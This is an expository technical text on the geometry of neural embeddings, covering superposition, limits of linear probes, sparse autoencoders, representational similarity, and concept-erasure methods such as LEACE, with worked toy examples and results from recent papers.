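Seven evenly spaced points on a circle have a separability index of about 1.95 bits, because you can always predict a lot about one coordinate from the other. No straight line passes through more than two of the points, so the mixture index is only 2/7. Engels and colleagues applied the scores to 1,000 groups of features that a sparse autoencoder had found in GPT-2. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features. Combining the scores differently moved the months down to 105th.

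The separability index can also miss independent signals, because it allows only rotations. The original colour-and-shape example is an exact sum of two independent signals, but their vectors aren't at right angles. Its lowest mutual information is 1 bit, compared with 0 for the embedding (c, s). Whitening the points first would remove this difference.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The team then moved the internal vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only eight questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can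 calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues write that an early version of their paper started a debate about whether such features count as non-linear. The debate led researchers to separate the claim that a model's internal vectors are sums of features from the claim that every feature lies along a single line. The weekday circle contradicts only the second claim, because its points lie in an ordinary plane and the model can add them to other features. The team also acknowledges that its definition is purely statistical, and that it is unclear why the search found so few interpretable features of this kind.

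### Idioms

An idiom is an interaction concentrated in one combination. Suppose phrase embeddings are exactly additive except for "hot dog", which lies a distance d from where the sum would put it. In a two-by-two table that pairs "hot" and "cold" with "dog" and "soup", predicting any phrase from the other three gives an error of d, so you can't tell from the errors which phrase is the idiom. In a table of 25 adjectives and 25 nouns, predicting each phrase from all the others still gives an error of d for "hot dog", but only about 0.04d for other phrases with "hot" or "dog" and less than 0.002d for the rest. The idiom is easy to find in the larger table, but it hardly affects the average score over 625 phrases.

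Trager and colleagues used an image generator to illustrate such an interaction in the phrase "green house". The generator produced pictures in which "house" changed the meaning of "green" when they gave it the phrase's full embedding. When they used the sum of the ideal words, "green" only described the colour of the house.

A more flexible rule for combining words may not help, because nothing in "lady" and "bird" indicates that a ladybird is a beetle. Nagar and colleagues found that a small neural network that could represent interactions predicted compound words no better than ridge regression, which is linear. The simplest fix is to give a common idiom its own column, as if it were a single word. Guo and colleagues point out that sarcasm, as in "Great job, you broke it again", is harder because the meaning depends on the context. A column for "great job" would need different vectors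 for sincere and sarcastic uses.

### Word order

Adding plain word vectors can't represent word order, because "cat chases dog" and "dog chases cat" contain the same words. Suppose "cat" contributes (2, 1) to the sentence embedding as subject and (1, −1) as object, while "dog" contributes (−2, −1) as subject and (−1, 1) as object. "Cat chases dog" is then (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 2), and "dog chases cat" is (−2, −1) + (1, −1) = (−1, −2). If the attribute matrix has one column for each word, both sentences have the same row, so any additive model must predict the same embedding for both. If these are the only two sentences, least squares predicts their average, (0, 0).

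Separate columns for "cat as subject" and "cat as object" solve the problem, and the embedding is then an exact sum. Each column represents a combination of a word and a role, so the attribute matrix now encodes the interaction. However, this requires estimating more vectors. A thousand nouns in two roles need 2,000 vectors, and sentences with the cat as subject provide no direct information about the vector for the cat as object. Andreas's rule is a compromise that uses a matrix for each position and needs only one vector per word.

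A noun's position doesn't always match its role. In "the dog was chased by the cat", the dog comes first but is the one being chased. If the model represents who did what, columns for first and second noun would group this sentence with the wrong ones.

Testing how SBERT handles roles would require template sentences that use the same ten nouns as both subjects and objects. An analyst could then compare how well 10 noun columns and 20 noun-and-role columns predict the embeddings of left-out sentences. If the 20 columns did much better, the embedding would contain information about roles that a sum of plain word vectors can't represent.

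## What if there are more signals than dimensions?

An embedding can carry more signals than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The signals' vectors then can't all be at right angles to each other. In a plane, for example, only two can be. This overlap has little effect on the additive test, which predicts embeddings from attributes, but it makes attributes harder to predict from embeddings.

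### Three signals in a plane

Suppose every item is either red or not, round or not, and large or not. All eight combinations are equally common, so each signal is on half the time and the three are independent. An item's embedding is the sum of the vectors for the signals that are on: (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for round and (−0.5, −0.87) for large. These vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The last column below shows the output of the best linear probe for red, ½ + ⅔x₁, which ought to be 1 for red items and 0 for the rest:

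| Signals that are on | Embedding | Probe for red |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| red | (1, 0) | 1.17 |
| round | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.17 |
| large | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.17 |
| red, round | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.83 |
| red, large | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.83 |
| round, large | (−1, 0) | −0.17 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0.50 |

The additive test still works here. Every embedding is an exact sum, so least squares recovers all three vectors, and any seven items predict the eighth perfectly. The correlation test gives two canonical correlations of 1, because both coordinates are weighted sums of the attributes. But two coordinates can give at most two components, so counting components misses one of the three signals.

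The linear probe does worse. Its mean squared error for red is 1/12, and the variance of red is 1/4, so the probe explains only two thirds of the variance. The results for round and large are the same. With a cut-off at ½, the probe classifies six of the eight items correctly, but its output is exactly ½ for the item with all three signals and the item with none. These two items have the same embedding because the three vectors add up to zero, so no method can tell them apart from the embedding.

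### The m/n limit

The two thirds is an instance of a general limit. If n signals are uncorrelated and an embedding has m dimensions, linear probes explain at most m/n of a signal's variance on average. The proof needs only a table of squared correlations:

1. Whiten the embedding, so that its m coordinates are uncorrelated. This doesn't change what a linear probe can read.
2. Write down the squared correlation of each signal with each coordinate. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the n rows of the table add up to the shares that the n probes explain.
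3. Because the signals are uncorrelated too, each column adds up to the share of that coordinate's variance that the signals explain, which is at most 1.
4. The whole table therefore adds up to at most m, so the n explained shares average at most m/n.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, states the same limit in terms of error. When an embedding with m dimensions holds n uncorrelated signals of variance 1, any linear reader has a total squared error of at least n − m.

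The limit applies to the average, so an embedding can represent some signals better than others. An embedding that stored red and round at right angles and left out size would have explained shares of 1, 1 and 0, which also average two thirds. The limit doesn't apply to correlated signals. If the three attributes were red, green and blue and every item had exactly one of these colours, the embeddings would be the three corners of a triangle, and linear probes would read every colour perfectly. Any two of the three columns determine the third, so there are only two attributes to read.

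In all of Guo and colleagues' experiments with labelled attributes, the embeddings had more dimensions than there were attributes. The limit therefore didn't restrict how well probes could read those attributes as a group. But the embeddings may also have carried many unlabelled signals, which could interfere with the labelled ones.

### Why writing is easier than reading

The limit doesn't apply to the additive test, because the test fits each coordinate separately. It needs enough varied items to estimate n vectors, regardless of the number of dimensions. With enough items, it could recover the vectors of a thousand signals in ten dimensions.

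A reader instead has to recover the signals from their sum. Projecting an item's embedding onto red's vector gives 1 if the item is only red, ½ if it is red and round, and 0 if it is red, round and large. Researchers call this unwanted contribution from the other signals interference.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two properties. They define linear representation as a model's internal vector being a weighted sum of feature vectors, and linear accessibility as linear probes being able to read the features back. Earlier work, including that of Elhage and colleagues, often assumed that the first implied the second. Garg and colleagues also show that the direction for reading a signal must be nearly at right angles to the other signals' vectors, but the signals' vectors don't have to be nearly at right angles to one another.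 In the original two-signal example, (1, 1) reads colour perfectly because it is at right angles to shape's vector, (1, −1). With three signals in the plane, no direction is at right angles to the vectors for both round and large, so none can read red without interference.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether a statistical test could detect superposition. The additive test can partly do this for listed signals. If it predicts left-out embeddings accurately and more than m independent attributes have vectors clearly different from zero, then more attributes affect the embedding than its m dimensions. But this doesn't show that the attributes can be recovered from the embedding. Suppose the embedding stored only how many of the three signals were on. The additive test would fit perfectly, with the same vector for red, round and large, but the embedding couldn't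 distinguish an item that was only red from one that was only round.

An incomplete list of attributes makes the additive test's results look worse here too. If red is the only listed attribute in the three-signal example, the test still finds the right vector for red, (1, 0), because the other signals are uncorrelated with it. But red explains only a third of the embedding's variance, and the rest looks like noise. With 1,000 independent signals of equal strength, a list of 47 would explain less than 5 per cent of the variance even if the embedding were an exact sum of the signals. Adding more items wouldn't help, because the missing signals vary among the new items too.

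### Sparse signals and compressed sensing

Signals are sparse if only a few are on at once. For example, most possible topics are absent from any one sentence. Sparsity makes collisions rare. In the three-signal example, the best reader can recover the signals exactly at six of the eight points but not at (0, 0), so it explains 75 per cent of each signal's variance. If each signal is on only a tenth of the time, almost every item at (0, 0) has no signals on, and the best reader explains 99 per cent. The best linear probe explains 67 per cent however rare the signals are.

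Compressed sensing, a theory that Candès, Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s, shows how to recover a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums if the list is sparse, meaning that most of the numbers are zero. One of its methods, basis pursuit, picks the list that fits the sums and has the smallest total of absolute values. For example, the point (1, 0) fits red = 1 + t, round = t and large = t for any t, because equal amounts of the three vectors cancel. The total is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the method correctly finds red alone. It also succeeds with two signals on if we rule out negative values. With all three on, the vectors cancel and the method wrongly finds no signals.

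Compressed sensing needs far fewer dimensions than linear reading. If at most k of n signals are on at once, it can recover them exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), provided that the signals' vectors are suitably spread out, as random ones usually are. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions linear probes need to read every signal to within a fixed error. They prove that a number proportional to k² log n is enough and that at least

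(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary, again up to a constant factor. For a million signals with ten on at once, and leaving out the constants, these formulas give about 115 dimensions for compressed sensing and between 500 and 1,400 for linear probes.

Garg and colleagues show that k² log n dimensions are enough by choosing unit vectors whose dot products with one another are all below ε/k, where ε is the permitted error. Interference from k active signals then adds up to less than ε. The lower bound is harder to prove because the reading directions may differ from the signals' own vectors. If the embedding has too few dimensions, a table of readings with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. They apply this fact to many subsets of signals to find one signal that receives interference from many others in the same direction.

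Explained variance is a misleading score for rare signals because their variances are tiny. A signal that is on in ten inputs out of a million has a variance of about 0.00001. A probe that is always off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, a thousand times the variance, yet a cut-off at ½ would classify every input correctly. Linear probes can therefore read a million rare signals from about a thousand dimensions even though, under the m/n limit, they explain at most 0.1 per cent of the variance on average.

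### The toy models of 2022

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Elhage and colleagues then produced superposition in very small networks. Each network compressed n artificial features into m numbers and tried to reconstruct them, with larger penalties for errors on more important features. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

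A purely linear network with m dimensions stored only the m most important features. When the last step also set negative outputs to zero (ReLU), the network could store more features than it had dimensions, provided the features were often zero. With five features and two dimensions, it stored only two features when none of them was ever zero. It stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors, when features were zero 80 per cent of the time, and all five, as a pentagon, when they were zero 90 per cent of the time.

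The three-signal example shows why ReLU helps. If only red is on, reading along the three vectors gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative numbers to zero gives the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. Elhage and colleagues found the same triangle in some of their networks. They calculated that each of its features takes up two thirds of a dimension, which here equals the share a linear probe explains.

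Correlated features tended to get vectors at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. When there were too few dimensions, the network merged two correlated features and stored only their sum. No method would then be able to separate the two features, because the difference between them is lost.

These networks have only one linear step followed by ReLU, so they can't recover features as well as compressed sensing can. Elhage and colleagues therefore use compressed sensing to set an upper bound on superposition. If each feature is on with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number that are on at once, so the bound on the number of features, n, grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, m. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition probably also occurs in real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric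 shapes do.

### Comparing networks that store the same signals

Two networks may store the same signals along different overlapping directions. Standard similarity measures then underestimate how alike the networks are.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, prove this for measures that pair the neurons of two networks one to one and average the correlations. A neuron here is one coordinate of a network's internal vector. If the signals are uncorrelated and equally variable, the correlation between two neurons depends only on how each weights the signals. A neuron that carries one signal has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a neuron that mixes that signal equally with two others. If one network's neurons equally mix signals (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other's mix (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on,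 matched neurons share one of their two signals and have a correlation of only ½. Rotating one network's axes can also lower the correlations, so the argument doesn't require more signals than dimensions.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) studies three measures that are less sensitive to the choice of axes. Representational similarity analysis calculates how similar each pair of items is within each network, then correlates the two lists of similarities. Linear centred kernel alignment is closely related to it, and the third measure is how well a linear regression predicts one network's vectors from the other's.

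Suppose z lists an item's signals and a network turns it into the vector Bz. The dot product of two items' vectors is then zᵀGz′, where G = BᵀB holds the dot products between the signals' own vectors. If the signals are uncorrelated and equally variable, averaging over many items removes z, and the first two measures both approach

tr(G₁G₂) / √(tr(G₁²) · tr(G₂²)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result depends on how the two networks arrange the signals, even if the signals are identical. For independent random directions, it is about m/(m + n), which is close to m/n when m is much smaller than n. But it is still only about one half when m equals n, so part of the drop comes from the random directions not being at right angles, and not from a shortage of dimensions.

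For regression, Liu and colleagues derive the error from the same matrices. With independent random directions, the explained share averages m/n. A linear readout of the first network can recover only m of the n independent mixtures of signals, and each coordinate of the second network is a random mixture of all n signals.

Simulations with 1,000 signals, with 2 to 64 on at once, closely matched these formulas. Liu and colleagues also found that the measures can rank pairs of networks wrongly. In one of their settings, each network stores 1,000 signals, with about 5 per cent on at once. By the formula above, two networks with 449 dimensions that share 70 per cent of their signals score about 0.22. If the networks share all their signals but one has only 150 dimensions, they score about 0.20.

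Neither paper's proofs cover canonical correlation, but the same reasoning applies when we use it to compare two networks. If both networks store the same n signals in m dimensions each, using independent random directions, the squared canonical correlations average m/n. With 1,000 signals and 100 dimensions, that average would be 0.1, although the highest correlation, before squaring, would be about 0.6.

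The correlation test compares an embedding with attributes rather than with another embedding, so superposition alone doesn't lower its scores. If the attributes include every signal, all m correlations are 1, as in the three-signal example. If they include only red and round, the two correlations are 1 and 0.58, and if they include only red, the single correlation is 0.82.

### Does recovering the signals restore the similarity?

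Both teams tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders before comparing networks. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Comparing the autoencoders' features instead of the neurons raised the one-to-one matching score for the 16- and 32-neuron pairs but lowered it for the 8-neuron pair, possibly because its two networks had stored different features.

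Longon and colleagues found a similar pattern in image-recognition networks. The score rose in both layers they tested of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, but fell in a middle layer of ResNet50. Regression predictions of the other network's neurons generally improved, although their proof doesn't cover regression. But when they replaced the neurons in both networks, regression scores fell in every case except the 32-neuron toy networks. They suggest that the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

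Autoencoder features also predicted brain scans of people looking at photographs better than the original neurons, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer. These figures come from one person, and the other three showed similar patterns. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new, useful features instead of undoing superposition.

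Liu and colleagues had firmer evidence from artificial data, where they knew the true signals. They trained networks to compress 1,024 signals, with 32 or 64 active at a time, and then recover them. Regression between the compressed vectors explained less as compression increased, while regression from the recovered signals explained nearly everything until there were too few dimensions to recover the signals. Autoencoders that never saw the true signals restored most of the lost similarity.

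In a test on real networks, Liu and colleagues compared layers of the image models DINO and CLIP on 50,000 photographs. In most comparisons, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model better than the first model's original vectors did. But they trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct each model from the other, and gave them twice as many features as the models had dimensions. Either choice could improve the predictions even without superposition.

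### Finding signals that nobody listed

Independent component analysis looks for signals without using labels. It whitens the embedding, then rotates it to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. In the original two-signal example, this recovers colour and shape exactly, because the whitened coordinates are independent when the axes line up with colour and shape but not after a 45-degree turn. The method therefore avoids the blends c + s and c − s, which canonical correlation analysis can return when its correlations are tied. It requires the signals to be independent in the data, and it can't separate two normally distributed signals, because their whitened distribution is the same under every rotation.

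Shi and colleagues point out that independent component analysis also returns at most m directions, so it can't give red, round and large a direction each. Principal component analysis has the same limit, and it doesn't help here anyway because the eight embeddings vary equally in every direction.

Sparse autoencoders can return more than m directions. The encoder turns an embedding into a long list of numbers called latents, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding up one vector for each active latent. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one signal.

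The three-signal example shows how this can fail. Apart from the point at (0, 0), the embeddings form a hexagon. An autoencoder with six latents can give each corner its own latent and rebuild every embedding perfectly with at most one active latent. One latent would mean "red and round" and another "red but neither round nor large", but none would simply mean "red". This solution is sparser than the true one, which needs two active latents for a red round item.

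Real autoencoders have related faults. Shi and colleagues describe several:

- Latents may split one concept into narrower ones, or a specific latent may take over some cases from a general one, which researchers call absorption. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a design that also has to rebuild the vectors from smaller sets of latents cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05. It explained two percentage points less variance.
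- Many latents may never become active. In very large autoencoders, up to 90 per cent did nothing until researchers found remedies, which cut the share to 7 per cent in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.
- Training again from a different random start can produce different latents.
- On several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

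The designer also chooses the number of latents, so it isn't a count of signals. An autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can rebuild its input accurately without finding the true directions, and that proofs that it will find them depend on strict conditions, such as very sparse signals. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines when a set of features is well defined, comparing the features to the words in a dictionary. Under its conditions, any dictionary with one word fewer that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation.

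Known attributes can provide a check on autoencoders. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence. Makelov's team used averages to calculate a vector for each attribute value, as Trager and colleagues do for ideal words. Autoencoders trained on sentences from this task did nearly as well as these vectors in tests of how edits changed GPT-2's answers. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse in every test, though the researchers had spent less effort tuning them.

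As of 2026, sparse autoencoders are a practical way to find candidate signals in superposition, but researchers still need other evidence that a latent matches a signal. Adding latents to the attribute matrix and running the two tests wouldn't provide that evidence, because latents are computed from the embedding and would do better than shuffled data whatever they meant. A fairer check is to work out what a latent seems to respond to, such as French text, and then label new items for that property without looking at their embeddings.

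## Can one signal be removed without disturbing the others?

If an embedding stores its signals separately, an analyst should be able to delete one and still read the others. A model that uses the embedding should also perform as well as before, unless its task needs the deleted signal. Deletion can therefore check a positive result from the two tests, but the outcome depends heavily on which direction the analyst deletes.

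### Removing colour from the small example

The usual way to delete a direction is projection, which moves every point along that direction until its component there is zero. An obvious choice is the direction that a linear probe uses. In the colour-and-shape example, the line that separates red from blue with the widest margin is x₁ + x₂ = 0, and its normal, the direction perpendicular to it, is (1, 1). Projecting out (1, 1) leaves

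½(c + 2s)(1, −1).

All four points now lie on one line, and their positions depend on c + 2s, which still has a correlation of 0.447 with colour. A second round would train a new probe and delete its direction too. The only direction left is (1, −1), so deleting it would move every point to (0, 0) and remove shape as well as colour.

Projecting out colour's own attribute vector, (2, 1), works much better. It leaves s(0.6, −1.2), which contains no colour, and x₁ − 2x₂ still equals 3s. The embedding had stored the two signals separably, so the first attempt failed only because it deleted the wrong direction.

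### Reading and writing directions

A signal's reading direction gives the weights that recover it from the embedding. Its writing direction is the direction the embedding moves when the signal changes. For colour, the reading direction is (1, 1) and the writing direction is (2, 1). Only colour's reading direction has to be at right angles to shape's vector. Linear probes find reading directions, and the additive test finds writing directions. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls the first kind of fit a decoding probe and the second an encoding probe.

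Multiplying a reading direction by the covariance matrix of the embeddings gives the matching writing direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) takes this formula from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. In the example, the matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), so the reading direction (1, 1) becomes (6, 3), which is three times (2, 1). If colour and shape are correlated in the data, the result also includes some of shape's vector.

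The difference matters when we want to change a signal. Adding (4, 2) to the blue round item at (−1, −2) gives (3, 0), the red round item. If we instead move along (1, 1) until the colour reading matches red, we add (3, 3) and arrive at (2, 1), where the shape reading is 0, halfway between round and square.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar difference in three language models. They tested a range of directions, from one designed for reading to the difference between the averages of two groups of texts. They used each direction both as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the model's internal vector to change the output. For a fair comparison, they pushed along each direction until it had the same effect on unrelated text. In their main experiments, on truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering direction. For truthfulness, the best probe changed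 the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them often did better.

### Removing gender and age from film embeddings

In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues tried removal on MovieLens embeddings, which they had trained on ratings alone. They first trained linear probes on balanced samples, where guessing would be right half the time. The probes read gender with 73 per cent accuracy, age with 72 per cent and occupation with 59 per cent. The team then found the plane that best separated the two groups, projected out its normal and repeated this for ten rounds:

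| Embeddings | Typical rating error, in stars | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 73% | 72% |
| After removing gender | 0.93 | 54% | not reported |
| After removing age | 1.01 | not reported | 62% |
| Random, untrained | 1.26 | 50% | 50% |

Training reduced the error by 0.38 stars compared with random embeddings. Removing gender eliminated about 13 per cent of that improvement, and removing age eliminated about 34 per cent, even though the probe could still predict age better than chance.

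Part of the damage probably comes from the crude method, which deletes reading directions, as the failed attempt in the small example did. Ten rounds can delete ten of the 50 dimensions, but the averages of two groups differ along only one direction, and deleting it is enough to stop linear probes from telling the groups apart on the data used to find it. Deleting ten random directions would show how much damage any removal of this size does, but Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison. They do cite two methods from other teams that lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 53 and 50 per cent with an error of 0.92.

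Some of the harm to rating predictions may be unavoidable because taste depends on age. The scoring rule, DistMult, gives each possible rating of a film a score that is a weighted sum of the viewer's coordinates. If younger and older viewers have the same average embedding, each possible rating of a film has the same average score in both groups. The model can then no longer properly reflect that older viewers like some films more. This would happen even if age had a direction that it shared with no other signal.

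If age were entangled with other signals, removing it would also remove tastes unrelated to age. One check is to refit the model after the removal with each viewer's true age group as an extra input. If the error returned to 0.88, only age would have been lost. Another check is to probe for gender after removing age. Without these checks, the rise in error to 1.01 isn't evidence of entanglement.

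### Least-squares concept erasure

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues developed a more precise method, least-squares concept erasure, which removes everything a linear predictor could use to identify a concept while changing the embeddings as little as possible. They prove that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average embedding. This holds for any convex measure of error, such as squared error.

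One half of the proof shows that, under a convex error measure, a linear reader can't beat a constant guess if all groups have the same average embedding. The reader's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding, so every group has the same average output. Because the measure is convex, replacing each output with its group's average never increases the expected error, and here that replacement gives every item the same output.

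LEACE whitens the embeddings, projects out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and then undoes the whitening. In the small example, this amounts to reading colour as (x₁ + x₂)/3 and subtracting that multiple of (2, 1), so it uses both the reading and the writing direction. This leaves s(1, −1), so shape's vector is unchanged. Ordinary projection along (2, 1) also removed colour, but it changed shape's vector to (0.6, −1.2) and moved the points by an average squared distance of 5.2 instead of 5.

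Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. Linear probes could then predict gender no better than chance, while their accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. They also compared LEACE with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly deletes probe directions as *EXTRACT* does. To remove parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information readable.

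### Erasing a correlated signal

Even a precise eraser has to damage something when signals are correlated. In the collection with 40 red round, 10 red square, 10 blue round and 40 blue square items, LEACE turns the full example into (s − 0.6c)(1, −1). The items now have these positions along (1, −1):

| | round | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| blue | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Red and blue items both average 0, so a linear probe can't recover colour. But anyone who knows an item's shape can still tell its colour, because red items are always 1.2 lower than blue items of the same shape. The correlation between shape and its best linear prediction has also fallen from 1 to 0.8.

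Subtracting only colour's attribute vector would leave s(1, −1), with shape intact. A linear probe could still predict colour from the remaining embedding, but only using the information shape carries about it.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this choice is unavoidable. Suppose red and blue items have the same average embedding within each shape, but round and square items have different averages. Since red items are more often round, the overall averages for red and blue must differ. An eraser therefore can't hide colour from linear readers both overall and within each shape unless it also removes the linear shape signal.

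He and colleagues measured the cost on 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the embeddings useful for detecting a collapsed lung. The two are strongly correlated, as 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a collapsed lung. The scores below are the chance that a reader ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column compares only images with the same diagnosis:

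| Embeddings | Collapsed lung, linear probe | Collapsed lung, neural network | Chest tube, same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

Erasing the tube signal within each diagnosis cut the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 and hid the tube about as well as the original erasure. Most of the original loss therefore came from trying to hide the correlation between tube and diagnosis, not from the embedding storing the two signals inseparably. The same could be true of age in the film embeddings.

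Erasure can even add a signal. Suppose the embedding in the correlated collection stores only shape, as s(1, −1). If we shift the red and blue items so that both groups average 0, the result is again (s − 0.6c)(1, −1), from which colour can be worked out exactly. The same effect appeared when He and colleagues subtracted the difference between group averages. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this raised a neural network's score for detecting the tube by 0.066 to 0.142. In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues also shifted group averages, to hide which conference published a paper. The accuracy of their linear probe fell from 55 to 10 per cent, but a linear probe can't detect this kind of leak.

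### What nonlinear readers can still recover

LEACE doesn't prevent a nonlinear probe from recovering the target signal. For example, it can't remove shape from the embedding (c, cs) in a balanced collection, because only the product of the coordinates reveals shape.

Real embeddings can leak an erased signal almost as badly. He et al. applied LEACE to four image models' embeddings of face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, but a small neural network still scored 0.86 to 0.90. A linear probe scoring at chance is therefore weak evidence that a signal has been removed.

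Newer methods aim to stop nonlinear models from recovering the erased attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects embeddings onto a limited number of dimensions, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. They found that erasure did less damage to the other signals in embeddings from more capable language models, which they attribute to the signals being better separated.

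Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce an erased embedding and another to rebuild the original from the erased embedding plus the true attribute. The erased embedding therefore has to keep everything except the attribute, and training penalises it for revealing the attribute. After erasure, classifiers using BERT embeddings of biographies could identify gender about 56 per cent of the time, close to chance, and profession about 74 per cent of the time. At the same gender accuracy, profession accuracy was 56 and 61 per cent with the two versions of Obliviator.

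Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased embedding is independent of the attribute. Their analysis also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, so the proof does not apply there and the good results are experimental evidence.

### Does the model use the signal?

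A signal can be readable from an embedding even if the model never uses it. Suppose the model's next step computes only x₁ − 2x₂, which equals 3s. Colour is still perfectly readable from the embedding, but it has no effect on the output. Removing colour with LEACE leaves the output at 3s, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use colour. Projecting out (1, 1) instead changes the output to 1.5c + 3s. An analyst could wrongly conclude from this change that the model relied on colour, when in fact the projection mixed colour into the output.

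The correlation and additive tests can't show whether a model uses a signal, because they only compare attributes with embeddings. An intervention changes the embedding and measures the effect on the output. According to earlier work described in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), an intervention should remove the whole signal and leave unrelated information alone. Elazar and colleagues introduced one such method, amnesic probing, in 2021. It deletes the information about a property that probes can decode, measures how the model's behaviour changes, and compares this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

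Belrose and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with LEACE, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasure had little effect on the prediction of missing words until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes detect parts of speech best at earlier layers, so the layer where a signal is easiest to detect isn't necessarily the one where removing it affects predictions most.

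They also erased parts of speech at every layer of seven larger language models. In the smallest LLaMA model, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older, less selective erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech. The random control deleted the same number of dimensions as LEACE but not necessarily the same amount of variance, so some of the increase under LEACE could come from making a larger change.

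The effect of an intervention also depends on the context. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) steered four language models towards 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. A direction worked well only if the model's output was sensitive to it, the text already made words for the concept fairly likely, and the direction pointed towards those words in that context. The same direction could promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another. Restricting probes to directions that affect the output improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent and reduced concept detection by only 3 per cent.

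A signal that a recommender ignores can still matter. Beattie and colleagues point out that companies often feed a recommender's embeddings into other systems, one of which may use that signal. The signal is also a privacy problem if someone else can read it, even if no system uses it.
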